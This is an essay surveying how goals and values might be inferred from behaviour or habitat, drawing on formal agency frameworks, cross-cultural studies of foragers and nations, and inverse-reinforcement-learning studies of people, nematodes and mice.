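Favouring short descriptions can also select the wrong goal. Another reader of *PreDCA* considered two accounts of human happiness. One defines it by certain chemical states in the brain, and the other by what people would value if they were much wiser. Ordinary human behaviour might promote both about equally, but the chemical account is probably shorter, so the formula would favour it. Soto hopes that simplicity will instead separate people's values from their biases, since a description that includes the biases would be longer. Both effects seem possible, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the one Soto hopes for is stronger.

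Soto's own example has a similar gap. The four items Alice picked are all red, but a botanist might also classify them all as fruit. "Pick red things" and "pick fruit" are both short descriptions of her goal, and an observer would have to see her refuse a radish or take a green pear to tell them apart.

Some differences between goals never appear in behaviour. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether one could change a utility function in situations far from the agent's actual behaviour without changing which policy is best. For example, one could set all utility to zero after an action the agent never takes. Kosoy agreed, and conceded that one of the conjectures was "obviously false" as stated. She suggested ways to repair it, but an observer would still need other evidence to learn what a creature would value in a place it always avoids.

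### Other tests for agents

Several other proposals start from a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares two ways of describing such a system. A *device* follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, whereas an *agent* does whatever best serves some goal. The paper uses Bayes' theorem to calculate which description is more probable given the system's behaviour, and demonstrates the method on objects moving around a simple grid. In the twenty-choice example, a device that stores all twenty turns needs a long description. But if the water is always on the left, the device's whole rule can be "turn left", which is so short that the observer should not be quick to conclude that the creature wants water.

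*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal test in which an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone diverted the stream so that the right-hand path led to water, a thirsty creature that knew about the change would start turning right, while a device that always turns left would not. The paper turns this test into an algorithm for finding agents from experimental results.

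Whether a system passes the test depends on what the observer allows to adapt. If someone rewires a thermostat so that its switch cools the room instead of heating it, the thermostat will not correct itself, but an engineer who had known about the wiring would have built it differently. The thermostat therefore passes only if the engineer counts as part of the system.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. The method compares the predictions an observer would make by assuming the goal with random guessing. For a single two-way choice, a creature that always seeks water scores 1 bit, one that seeks it 90% of the time scores about 0.53 bits, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

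In *Formalising the Intentional Stance*, McGregor, Virgo and colleagues (2024) express Dennett's idea mathematically for systems with inputs and outputs. They prove that every such system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, although the interpretation may be trivial. Being able to attribute goals to something is therefore no evidence that it is an agent, as Dennett already suggested with his lectern example.

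The table lists what an observer has to supply before using each proposal and how far its developers have taken it.

| Proposal | What the observer must supply | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | The complete physical state and its rule; a prior over goals; a theory of rational choice | Specified in outline; not computable |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Prior beliefs about how physics relates to computation; a programming language; a distribution of random policies | Theorems about the bridge transform; the method for inferring goals is only specified |
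| Orseau and colleagues | Inputs and outputs; possible goals; prior odds of agents and devices | Run in small grid worlds |
| Kenton and colleagues | A set of variables; results of experiments on them | A formal definition and algorithms |
| *Measuring Goal-Directedness* | A causal model; a goal, a class of possible goals, or variables that goals might concern | Proofs of several properties; small experiments |
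| McGregor and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Theorems |

The proposals that researchers have run rely the most on people to identify the system. This matters because a system often has more than one reasonable boundary. If we draw a thermostat's boundary around its sensor and switch, we have to describe its actions and goals differently than if we include the heater. Oesterheld and Kosoy try to do without such a boundary, but nobody has applied their methods to a realistic physical world. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that she and Appel had not yet proved any guarantees about how well agents in their framework would perform.

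### Whether every object computes everything

Any method that looks for programs in physics faces a philosophical objection. Putnam argued that an ordinary object can count as running any program of a simple kind. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, and someone could label them as the successive steps of a chess program. If such labeling were enough to make the rock run a program, the rock would also run the decision programs of creatures with every possible goal, and an observer could find any values in any object.

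The bridge transform blocks this argument by testing whether the rock would change if the program's output were different. The rock would look the same whether the chess program moved its queen or its bishop, so the labels do not show that it is playing chess. A critic could propose that the rock's vibrations do depend on the chess moves. Kosoy answers in AXRP that an observer should start with a prior that allows many connections between physics and computation but favours simple ones, and then use evidence to narrow them down. This prior would disfavour a hypothesis that connects a rock to chess, because the hypothesis would be extremely complicated.

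This is a good answer, but it makes the result depend on the observer's beliefs. Kosoy and Appel point out that if a hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, the bridge transform treats that fact as physically present. Two observers who know different mathematics could then disagree about which programs the universe runs. They suggest the disagreement may disappear because observers are part of the universe, so anything they know has left a physical trace in them. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that the observers would agree.

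### Fates worse than not existing

The most serious problem Kosoy acknowledges is that the framework limits which values an agent can act on. The original bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the same universe might reveal further computations. Kosoy told AXRP that, for all an agent using the framework knows, suffering people might be encoded below the level of quantum fields. An agent that prepares for the worst would always have to assume that a program it dislikes is running, so its preference that the program not run would never affect its choices.

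The framework therefore requires values to be *monotonic*, which means that running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy calls this principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room or a green one. It may prefer green to red, but no outcome can be worse than having neither experience, and none can be better than having both. The agent therefore cannot prefer not existing to being in the red room.

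People can imagine fates worse than death, and many care about preventing suffering, not just about adding happy lives. An observer who used the original framework would have to misdescribe them. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. People may not be the kind of agent the theory describes, or an agent may never be certain that death is the end, so that a preference for death reflects hope of something better. One could also accept the principle as correct, or conclude that something is wrong with the mathematics.

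*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduces a new bridge transform that starts from the possibilities in which a universe runs no more computations than its physics requires. An agent can then be confident that a program is not running, and can prefer that it not run. This lets an observer represent a wish to prevent suffering. The paper proves that the new transform leaves beliefs unchanged if they are already about which computations run, as it should. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix and expected it to interfere with learning, because studying the world in more detail could overturn an earlier conclusion that some computation was absent. The observer may therefore lose the guarantee that more detailed physical knowledge only adds to what was known before.

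### Alien values and physical laws

Kosoy gave a more general reason for optimism in a forum exchange. She imagined people discovering an intelligent species, the Zerg, whose values and biases are unlike ours but who are willing to cooperate. If thousands of brilliant people studied the Zerg for many generations, she argued, they would probably learn what the Zerg want, and they could then do the same with a second species and a third. Kosoy thinks a mathematical procedure could discover the laws of physics automatically, and she concluded by analogy that a procedure for discovering values should exist too. The alternative, she argued, is that only Zerg can understand Zerg values, which would suggest that one person can never understand another's.

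Another participant objected that a procedure for extracting values can't be tested against new observations the way a proposed physical law can. If it wrongly classifies a Zerg habit as a value, its predictions of Zerg behaviour may still be perfect. The human researchers in the story might well agree on an answer, but they would be relying on the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the story doesn't show that these assumptions hold for Zerg. The Zerg could help by correcting the researchers, as long as the researchers knew how to interpret the corrections.

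The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that there is a single utility function to find, even in people. A person may consist of several processes with different goals. Preferences can also change over time or depend on which options are available, and the result of reflecting on them may depend on the order of reflection. Kosoy replied that people who notice a bias in themselves usually think "it was stupid of me to do X", not that they don't know what they want. To her, this suggests that behaviour has a rational part, which reveals values, and an irrational part.

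She added that an observer should give more weight to what a creature would do after careful thought. Suppose someone chooses a homeopathic remedy when in a hurry but a conventional one when there is time to examine the evidence. The observer should conclude that this person wants to get well and has not always thought it through, even if the hurried choice is much more common. Similarly, if the Zerg disagree about whether blue cubes are sacred but would all accept on reflection that they are, the observer should count blue cubes among the things the Zerg value.

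Christiano asked how this would work for a committee whose members want different things. Kosoy showed that a committee acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it chooses a policy under which no member could do better without another doing worse. Christiano answered that real committees have not reached such an efficient compromise, and that assuming they have avoids the difficulty. An observer would have to work out how the members would settle their differences, which their past decisions may not determine.

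## How well environments predict behaviour and values on Earth

All the formal methods need a system to examine, but an observer who knows only a world's laws and conditions has to predict behaviour and values from the habitat alone. The main answers disagree about how much the habitat can reveal. If natural selection makes values predictable, creatures in similar habitats should live alike and, to some extent, want similar things. If physics determines only the means creatures use, or accidents of history shape what they want, creatures in similar habitats should find food and water in similar ways but agree much less about anything else. Human societies provide a test, because people have settled nearly every habitat on land and ethnographers have recorded how hundreds of groups lived there.

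### Foragers and their animal neighbours

Barsbai, Lukas and Pondorfer (2021), in *Local convergence of behavior across species*, compared the behaviour of 339 hunter-gatherer populations with that of the mammals and birds around them. Most of the descriptions of these populations date from the nineteenth century. For each population, they listed the mammal and bird species living within 25 kilometres of the centre of its range, averaged those species' typical behaviours, and compared the averages with the population's own behaviour.

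People tend to store more food in places where a larger share of the mammal species hoard it. The Mbuti of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, for example, store little food, and seven of the 171 mammal species around them (4%) hoard it, compared with an average of 22% across all locations studied.

The comparison covered fifteen behaviours. Some have obvious animal counterparts, but others match only loosely, as these six show.

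| Behaviour | People | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food storage | Quantity stored | Share of species that hoard | Share of species that hoard |
| Polygyny | Share of men with several wives | Share of species in unstable groups | Distinctiveness of male plumage |
| Paternal care | Share of the diet from men's work | Share in which males feed or carry young | Share in which only males care for young |
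| Marrying out | Whether partners come from other communities | Distance moved before breeding | Distance moved before breeding |
| Divorce | How easy it is to obtain | No data | Share of pairs that split up each year |
| Social classes | Whether there are established leaders or elites | Share with non-breeding helpers | Share with unrelated non-breeding helpers |

Barsbai and colleagues found links between people and animals for fourteen of the fifteen behaviours. The exception was whether men stay near their birthplace while women move away. This count slightly overstates the evidence, because people resemble the local mammals in marrying out but the link with birds runs the other way, and three of the behaviours have data for only mammals or only birds.

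For most behaviours, effect size is the number of standard deviations by which human behaviour changes when the animal average rises by one standard deviation. With a single predictor, this number is also the correlation, and its square is the share of variation the predictor explains. A correlation of 0.5 would count as strong in this kind of research but would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained.

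Three checks suggest that the environment is responsible for the similarities in behaviour between people and local animals. Barsbai and colleagues compared people with animals from similar places elsewhere in the world, matched for vegetation zone, latitude, altitude and closeness to the sea, and still found a resemblance. When they accounted for these environmental features directly, the links between people and animals weakened, as expected if the environment produces them. The features also correlated with behaviour in much the same way in people, mammals and birds.

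Some links depend on how the data are analysed. Men's average age when they have their first child ranges from under twenty in some populations to thirty or more in others, and local animals tend to breed later where men do. But this link is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for coasts and the far north. According to the University of Bristol's *Foraging humans, mammals and birds who live in the same place*, nobody yet knows which features of the environment affect which behaviours, or how.

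A bigger limitation for predicting a single unknown species is that the study compares people with an average over many species, and the species in one habitat differ widely. Even at the location where hoarding is most common, 42% of the mammal species don't hoard. No more than a fifth of the mammal species at any location have non-breeding helpers. An observer who knew the habitat perfectly would learn only the odds that a species behaves in a certain way, and for many behaviours the best guess would be the same everywhere.

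### Environment against ancestry

In 2015 the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Charles Perreault compared how well behaviour is predicted by the environment and by cultural history, the main alternative explanation. They used records of 172 Native American societies in western North America, whose territories included mountains, coasts and deserts. For each of 457 traits, such as whether people add salt to their food, they built a statistical model that predicted which societies had it. The possible predictors were the local ecology, how closely a society's language was related to those of other societies, and how far away those societies lived. They counted the last two as cultural history.

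History had a larger total effect than the environment for 70% of the traits. In ASU News' *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior*, Perreault says a tribe makes baskets or marries in a certain way largely because its ancestors did so hundreds or thousands of years ago. He thinks some of this inertia may have lasted 15,000 years.

Whether the environment or shared history better predicts behaviour depends on the type of behaviour. *Behavioral convergence in humans and animals* (Hill and Boyd, 2021), a commentary on both studies, reports that the environment explained a substantial amount of variation, especially in technology and in how people got their food. Relatedness of language, which reflects shared history, explained the food-related behaviours equally well and was a better predictor of political organisation, religious practice and kinship. These last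 three probably have the most to do with what people care about beyond staying alive.

Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, argued that the analysis was too flawed to support any reliable conclusion. Their main objection concerns the way Mathew and Perreault measured total effects, which was to add up the sizes of the coefficients in each class of predictor, ignoring plus and minus signs. Even a predictor that is pure noise gets a coefficient that differs from zero by chance. If those coefficients have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their average size is

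$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

Towner and colleagues counted six environmental predictors and eleven historical ones. Even if none of them predicted anything, the environment would score about $4.8\,\sigma$ and history about $8.8\,\sigma$, so history would look nearly twice as important. The evidence for very old traditions has the same weakness, because the models that reached further back in the language tree also used more predictors.

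Towner and colleagues found other problems when they tried to reproduce the results. The calculations did not converge on an answer for 24 of the 457 traits. For salt in food, the estimated effects were in the quadrillions. The method that summarised geographical distances also distorted them, so that societies at quite different latitudes received the same score.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Mathew and Perreault counted ten historical predictors and seven environmental ones, and argued that the difference hardly matters. They had kept only the best model for each trait, using a score that penalises every extra predictor, so useless predictors should rarely be included. This is only a partial answer, because a useless predictor still improves that score about one time in six, and a larger class gives this more chances to happen. Their stronger reply is that their conclusions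 did not change when they repeated the analysis after subtracting what noise would contribute to each coefficient, and then again without the 29 traits that had extreme results.

I would put little weight on the exact figure of 70%.

The case for history in general is safer. The best models for almost all the traits included both kinds of predictor, and Towner and colleagues agree that human cultures show strong regional and linguistic patterns.

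Counting geographic distance between societies as part of their cultural history also biases the results towards history. Bromham and Yaxley (2023) point out in *Neighbours and relatives* that nearby cultures share much of their environment as well as many inherited traits. If two neighbouring tribes both dry salmon because they live on the same river, and the river is not among the recorded environmental features, the model can attribute the similarity to history.

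### How both findings can be true

Barsbai and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same 172 societies. Most of the links with local animals remained, though they were less precise, and a few disappeared, including the one for eating meat. These societies therefore provide evidence for both findings.

The studies asked different questions. Suppose the environment explains 16% of the variation in some practice and ancestry explains 40%. A study that looks for a link with the environment will find a correlation of 0.4, while a study that compares environment with ancestry will find that ancestry matters more. The studies also covered different behaviours, which widens the gap between their results. Barsbai and colleagues could include only behaviours that animals also have, which leaves out ceremonies and origin stories, whereas Mathew and Perreault included rituals as well as subsistence.

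People also adapt to a place by learning from others. A group that moves from the forest to the coast may learn fishing from its new neighbours within a generation but keep its old marriage rules for centuries. In Mathew and Perreault's analysis, the fishing would count as an effect of the environment and the marriage rules as an effect of history, although the group learned both from other people.

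An observer would still need to know in advance which behaviours will follow the habitat and which will follow tradition, and Hill and Boyd say that no complete theory predicts this. In their example, the size of human residential groups varies with ecology much as it does in other species, but other animals would have been a poor guide to the scale of human cooperation. Hunter-gatherers sometimes cooperate in hundreds to hunt, build or make war, and no other vertebrate cooperates on that scale.

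### From behaviour to measured values

A family that stores food for the winter may be patient, anxious or planning a feast, so the behaviour alone doesn't show what the family values. Survey answers about what people care about, or which of two rewards they would choose, are more direct evidence of values, but these answers are also behaviour and need interpreting.

*The Ecology-Culture Dataset* (Wormley, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) covers nine ecological variables and many cultural ones for 220 countries. The cultural measures include values, personality and the strength of social norms, according to The Conversation's *Nearly 20% of the cultural differences between societies*. *How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?* (2023) used these data and found that ecology explains a substantial amount of cultural variation beyond what location and shared culture account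 for, averaging 16% with current ecological conditions and 20% with average conditions.

If the environment explains 20% of the variance in a behaviour, knowing the environment reduces the typical prediction error by only about 11%, because the error is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.8}$. Among the foragers in Barsbai and colleagues' study, men first married at 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 years. If habitat explained a fifth of the variance, predictions based on it would still typically be wrong by about 4.2 years.

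Some of the nine variables, such as population density and infectious disease, also depend partly on how people farm, build and treat the sick. An observer who had never seen the inhabitants would have to guess these variables or leave them out.

Farmers have to invest seed and labour months before the harvest. *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* (2016), by the economists Oded Galor and Ömer Özak, argues that where this investment brings a high return, people learn that waiting is worthwhile, and patient people prosper and pass their patience on. Galor and Özak measured the calories that crops could yield in each place given its climate, rather than actual yields, which depend on how people farm. Populations whose ancestors lived where potential yields were high tend to be more long-term oriented today. The spread of new crops after 1500 provided a further test because it changed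 potential yields in places where the climate had not changed.

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested Ester Boserup's idea that ploughing kept women out of farm work because it takes upper-body strength, which favoured men. They found that descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes to men and women today. The habitat is part of the explanation, because land suits some crops better than others and the plough helps more with wheat than with millet. But to predict the attitudes from the habitat, an observer would have to foresee the invention of the plough, the division of labour that followed, and the survival of the attitudes after most families had left farming.

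Both studies also found the pattern among children of immigrants, who live in the same country but whose ancestors came from different ones. Their present surroundings cannot easily explain these differences. Something their families brought from the ancestral country must, but it could be religion or family customs rather than any habits that farming there encouraged.

### Shared ancestry as a confounder

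Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but their languages and customs are similar because both inherited them from the same Polynesian population that lived over a thousand years ago. Treating them as two independent cases of island life producing the same custom therefore double-counts the evidence.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, used the relatedness of languages to measure nations' shared ancestry. Shared ancestry accounted for roughly half of the variation between nations in how traditional or secular people's values are, and for about 80% of the variation in how far people put security and survival ahead of self-expression. Yet of fifty highly cited studies of national values, only 8% included even one analysis that allowed for nations being close together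 or sharing ancestry.

They then simulated data for 236 nations in which one variable had no effect on another, but both were similar among neighbouring or related nations. A standard analysis should report a false link 5% of the time. The rate reached up to 77% when neighbouring nations were very similar, and 36% when related nations were. Common remedies, such as controlling for latitude, left it above 50% in the worst case.

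When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations with better controls, half the results were compatible with no link. They also cite an attempt to replicate 25 studies that trace modern national outcomes to historical conditions, in which more than half of the relationships weakened after controls for location. In another replication, many well-publicised links between infectious disease and political attitudes failed to hold. These findings are a reason for caution about the studies of crops and ploughs, which make similar claims, but they don't show that those studies are wrong.

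Controlling for location can also remove real effects of the environment. If neighbouring nations have similar values because they share a climate, attributing everything they share to their location will hide the climate's effect. The environment's influence could therefore be larger than the cautious estimates, but these data do not show how much larger.

Historical events can also change values in ways that geography would not predict. Hill and Boyd describe Joseph Henrich's argument that people's ties to their kin depend partly on ecology, since intensive farming requires cooperation, and partly on events such as church bans on marriage between relatives. Henrich thinks weaker kin ties eventually produced the individualism of modern Western societies. If he is right, an observer could have known everything about the soils and rainfall of medieval Europe and still missed one of the main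 causes of Europeans' later values.

### Differences within a society

Averages for whole nations hide the differences between the people in them. The Global Preference Survey covered roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries and measured their patience, trust, altruism, willingness to take risks, and readiness to return favours and punish unfairness. Armin Falk and colleagues reported in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) that these preferences vary substantially between countries and even more within them.

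If a tenth of the variation in patience lies between countries and habitat explains a fifth of that tenth, then habitat explains only 2% of the variation between individuals. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because careless survey answers inflate the variation within countries but largely cancel out in national averages. Still, a description of the climate would help very little in predicting what a particular inhabitant cares about.

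Neighbours who have lived in the same valley all their lives often want different things, which counts against the simple view that a habitat produces a set of values. These differences matter less to an observer who wants to know only what is typical of a population.

### What changes with an unknown species

Everyone in these studies belongs to one species with one evolved psychology, so an observer could infer less about creatures elsewhere than the data suggest. Researchers could ask how patient or trusting people are because they already knew that people have these traits. They did not have to infer from rainfall that people marry, care what others think of them, or tell stories about their origins. They also used human data to learn whether each environmental feature strengthens or weakens a trait. An observer of an unknown species would lack both the list of traits and the measurements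 needed to connect them with the habitat.

This objection applies only partly to Barsbai and colleagues' study. It found that the same features of the environment go with similar behaviour in people, other mammals and birds, even though the lineages that led to mammals and to birds separated about 300 million years ago. However, all three groups are warm-blooded vertebrates that care for their young, and Barsbai and colleagues chose the behaviours by looking for ones that people and animals share.

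In other ways, the data may understate how much a habitat reveals. Everyone on Earth lives with nearly the same gravity and a 24-hour day. These shared conditions can't explain differences between societies, but they may help explain what all societies have in common. Comparing Earth with a planet that takes months to rotate might reveal large effects of habitat that no comparison within Earth could show.

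The studies also describe habitats crudely. Barsbai and colleagues used vegetation zone, latitude, altitude and distance from the sea, whereas an observer with complete knowledge would know every spring and every poisonous plant. Some of the effects attributed to history may come from earlier habitats, which an observer with records of past climates and migrations could take into account. Andreas Pondorfer, one of Barsbai's co-authors, suggests in the University of Bristol article that farming peoples may still behave in ways that suited their ancestors before agriculture.

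Human beings may also be unusually hard to predict from their surroundings. Trade, stored food and clothing protect them from local conditions, and Hill and Boyd argue that social learning creates historical patterns that other species lack. A species with little culture might fit its habitat more closely, but one capable of building a civilisation would probably depend on social learning at least as much as people do, so its values could also be hard to predict from its habitat.

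### A study that would separate the views

The best test would compare peoples whose ancestry and environment are not correlated. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* explains that choosing only distant, unrelated societies does not fully remove the effects of ancestry, and that newer methods use the fact that neighbours are not always close relatives. For instance, Polynesian-speaking peoples settled both tropical atolls and temperate New Zealand, while speakers of unrelated languages live side by side in many parts of the world.

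Researchers could give one team only a detailed description of each society's habitat and another team only the society's family tree, and ask both to predict its values before anyone looked at the answers. Each team would develop its method on some language families and be scored on others, so that neither could succeed by recognising a relative of a society it had already seen. If the habitat team predicted diet well but did no better than chance on religion or fairness, that would support the view that physics limits how societies can pursue their goals without determining what those goals are. If it also predicted religion and fairness well, that would strongly support the view that selection makes values predictable.

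In a second stage, researchers would change what people need and observe what they keep doing. When a reliable shop opens in a village that has always stored food, families who stored it only to avoid hunger should gradually stop. Those who continue may value a full storehouse for itself or for the status it gives them. Researchers could not have identified these families from a description of the village's winters.

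The hardest stage would leave out humans. Researchers could develop a method on mammals and birds, then use it to predict the preferences of octopuses and social insects from their habitats, including choices between equally useful options. Correctly predicting when an octopus looks for shelter would be unsurprising on any of the views. It would be much better evidence that a habitat reveals what its inhabitants want if the method predicted which of two equally safe shelters the octopus prefers.

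## How well minds read minds unlike their own

A habitat may not reveal which of two equally safe shelters an octopus prefers, but anyone can find out by watching it. People routinely infer goals from behaviour, even though many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Perhaps behaviour narrows down the goals more than the theorems about identifiability suggest. Or perhaps people succeed because they resemble those they watch, and fill gaps in the evidence with what they would want themselves. If they depend on that resemblance, their success at reading other people is little evidence of how well anyone could read an unfamiliar kind of creature.

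Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states *theory of mind*, and have two main accounts of it. On the *theory* account, people apply general principles to whoever they are watching, such as that agents take efficient routes to what they want. On the *simulation* account, people imagine being in the other's position and work out what they would do. A chess player might predict a move because she knows that players protect their queens, or because she imagines playing the other side.

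Simulating another mind works only if that mind is similar to one's own. A theory of how minds work could in principle cover any agent, but people learned or evolved their theory among other people, so it may also fail for minds unlike theirs.

### The goal of a moving dot

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals by reasoning backwards from a plan. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. They told the participants the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

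The model assumes that every step takes effort until the agent reaches its goal, and that the agent usually but not always chooses the action that takes less effort. It then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the observed path, so a goal becomes more probable if an agent with that goal would have been likely to take that path.

Suppose the route to B is slightly shorter through the gap in the wall than round it, while the two routes to A are equally long. A dot heading for A might go round the wall half the time, and one heading for B only 27% of the time. If the dot goes round, A is then nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal. Participants gave ratings in about this ratio when the dot ignored a gap. When the wall had no gap and the dot took the same path, they rated A and B about equally.

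Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with a simple rule that uses only the dot's last movement. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, they saw complete journeys and predicted the route from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements.

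| What the model assumes | Present goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because the last movement usually reveals the goal. It fails when the last few steps fit two goals equally well and only the earlier part of the path favours one. No single model performs best in all three experiments, but in each one, the model that best explains the dots' movements also best matches people's judgements.

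These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy. Baker and colleagues drew the paths themselves, so the dots had no real goals to get right or wrong. Although the dots were called aliens, they behaved in familiar ways. They couldn't pass through walls, they mostly took short routes, and the participants knew that each was heading for one of three marked places. An observer of real aliens would have to work out which things could be goals.

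The results do not favour either the theory-based or the simulation account of theory of mind. Saxe had earlier argued against simulation, but Baker and colleagues accept that people could make the same judgements by applying a theory of rational action or by simulating, which means running their own planning in reverse. They suggest measuring how each participant moves through mazes and checking whether this predicts how that participant interprets others. If people simulate, someone who likes to take the long way round should not find it odd when a dot does the same.

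Studies of infants give some support to the idea of a general principle. Baker and colleagues describe experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which babies aged six to twelve months watched simple two-dimensional shapes move. The babies expected a shape to keep pursuing its goal by the most efficient route even after its surroundings changed. The shapes looked nothing like babies, so the babies did not need a physical resemblance to attribute goals to them, though they may still have assumed that the shapes plan as people do.

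### Temptation and false beliefs

A model that assumes agents are nearly rational will infer the wrong preferences for people who are tempted or misinformed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, therefore included temptation and false beliefs in their model and inferred them together with the preferences.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. If she had simply wanted donuts, she could have gone to an identical branch closer to where she started. Her behaviour makes sense if she discounts *hyperbolically*, dividing the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + d$. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

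Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice when she arrives and −4 one step later, while the cafe is worth 3 on arrival and 6 one step later.

| Where Alice is | Value of the donut shop | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 10 steps from the shop and 12 from the cafe | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 8 | 2.5 |
| Total with no discounting | 6 | 9 |

When she sets out, she prefers the cafe even to the closer donut branch, which is worth 0.64 to her if it is 9 steps away. Then she reaches the door of the other branch and changes her mind. Someone who foresaw this would take a longer route that avoids that branch.

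Evans and colleagues considered an agent who eats donuts on two days out of three and on the other day takes the long way round to the cafe. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as a random error. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. If the agent really was struggling with temptation, the simpler model infers the wrong preference from an accurate record of its behavior.

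False beliefs can produce the same path. The agent may have taken the longer route to reach a noodle shop, not knowing it was closed, and then settled for the cafe. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain such a detour, participants mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than attempts to avoid temptation. The researchers' model ranked the same explanations highest.

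The evidence that people can tell what an agent prefers when it gives in to temptation is weaker. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought that the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be an even split. There was also no correct answer to compare their judgements with. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement, and such a standard matters even more if the agent is not human.

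Their model also treats Alice's undiscounted total as her real preference. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Many people would accept it, but Alice might not while she is standing at the donut shop. The model could find her weakness only because psychologists had already studied temptation in people. An observer of an unfamiliar species would have no such research to suggest which weaknesses to test for.

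### What a worm wants

People are unlikely to understand a nematode by imagining being one, so it is a good test of whether behaviour can reveal the goals of an animal very unlike its observer. Biologists already knew that the worm *C. elegans* prefers the temperature at which it grew up if it had plenty of food there, and avoids that temperature if it starved. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) investigated how the worms reach the temperatures they prefer and what they find rewarding on the way.

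Researchers raised worms at 20°C, placed 80 to 150 of them at a time on a food-free plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. They described each worm's state by two numbers, the temperature and how fast it was changing. They assumed that a worm tends to keep moving as it already is and that steering takes effort. They used the tracks to calculate how valuable each state was to the worms.

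Fed worms valued being at a steady 20°C. In colder places they favoured rising temperatures, and in warmer places falling ones. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, which Yamaguchi and colleagues think may help them explore. Starved worms valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it, and whether the temperature was rising or falling didn't matter to them.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these results in several ways:

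- A model that included the change in temperature predicted new data better than one that used temperature alone.
- Simulated worms that followed the recovered strategy gathered near 20°C, as the real ones did.
- The fed worms' two patterns of movement were stronger than in any comparison based on randomly shuffled temperature records.
- When the researchers disabled the neurons known to detect changes in temperature, the worms stopped responding to those changes and headed inefficiently for colder places.

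The last check is especially useful because it tests the inferred strategy against facts about the worm's neurons that the method had not used to calculate it. But the researchers had used their knowledge of those neurons to choose the two numbers that describe a worm's state, so they did not have to discover from behaviour alone that temperature matters to a worm. An observer who had recorded only light and humidity would have inferred a different strategy.

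It is also unclear whether the worms value 20°C for itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that they associate it with food, in which case the temperature is a means to finding food. The fed worms' tracks would look the same either way. The comparison with starved worms provides better evidence, since it shows that the preference depends on whether the worms had food at that temperature.

### Mice in a labyrinth

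Mice are closer to us, and their goals change within minutes. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analysed the movements of 20 mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten were short of water and could drink at one end point. The other ten had enough water outside the maze and found none inside it.

The method describes a mouse's reward as a mixture of *goal maps*, each of which assigns a reward to every place. The mixture can change from second to second. For the thirsty mice, the method recovered a water map, with a high reward at the water, and a home map, with a high reward at the entrance, which led home. The water map had more weight at first, and the home map had more after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method also recovered a home map, but their second map gave moderate rewards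 to many places, a high reward to a spot near the entrance and a very low reward to home.

Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents whose goals they had chosen, and it recovered those goals accurately. With the real mice, they set aside a fifth of the paths, and the method predicted these much better than did methods that assume a single fixed reward. They acknowledge that the method needs over a hundred paths and relies on a standard assumption about how the animals choose.

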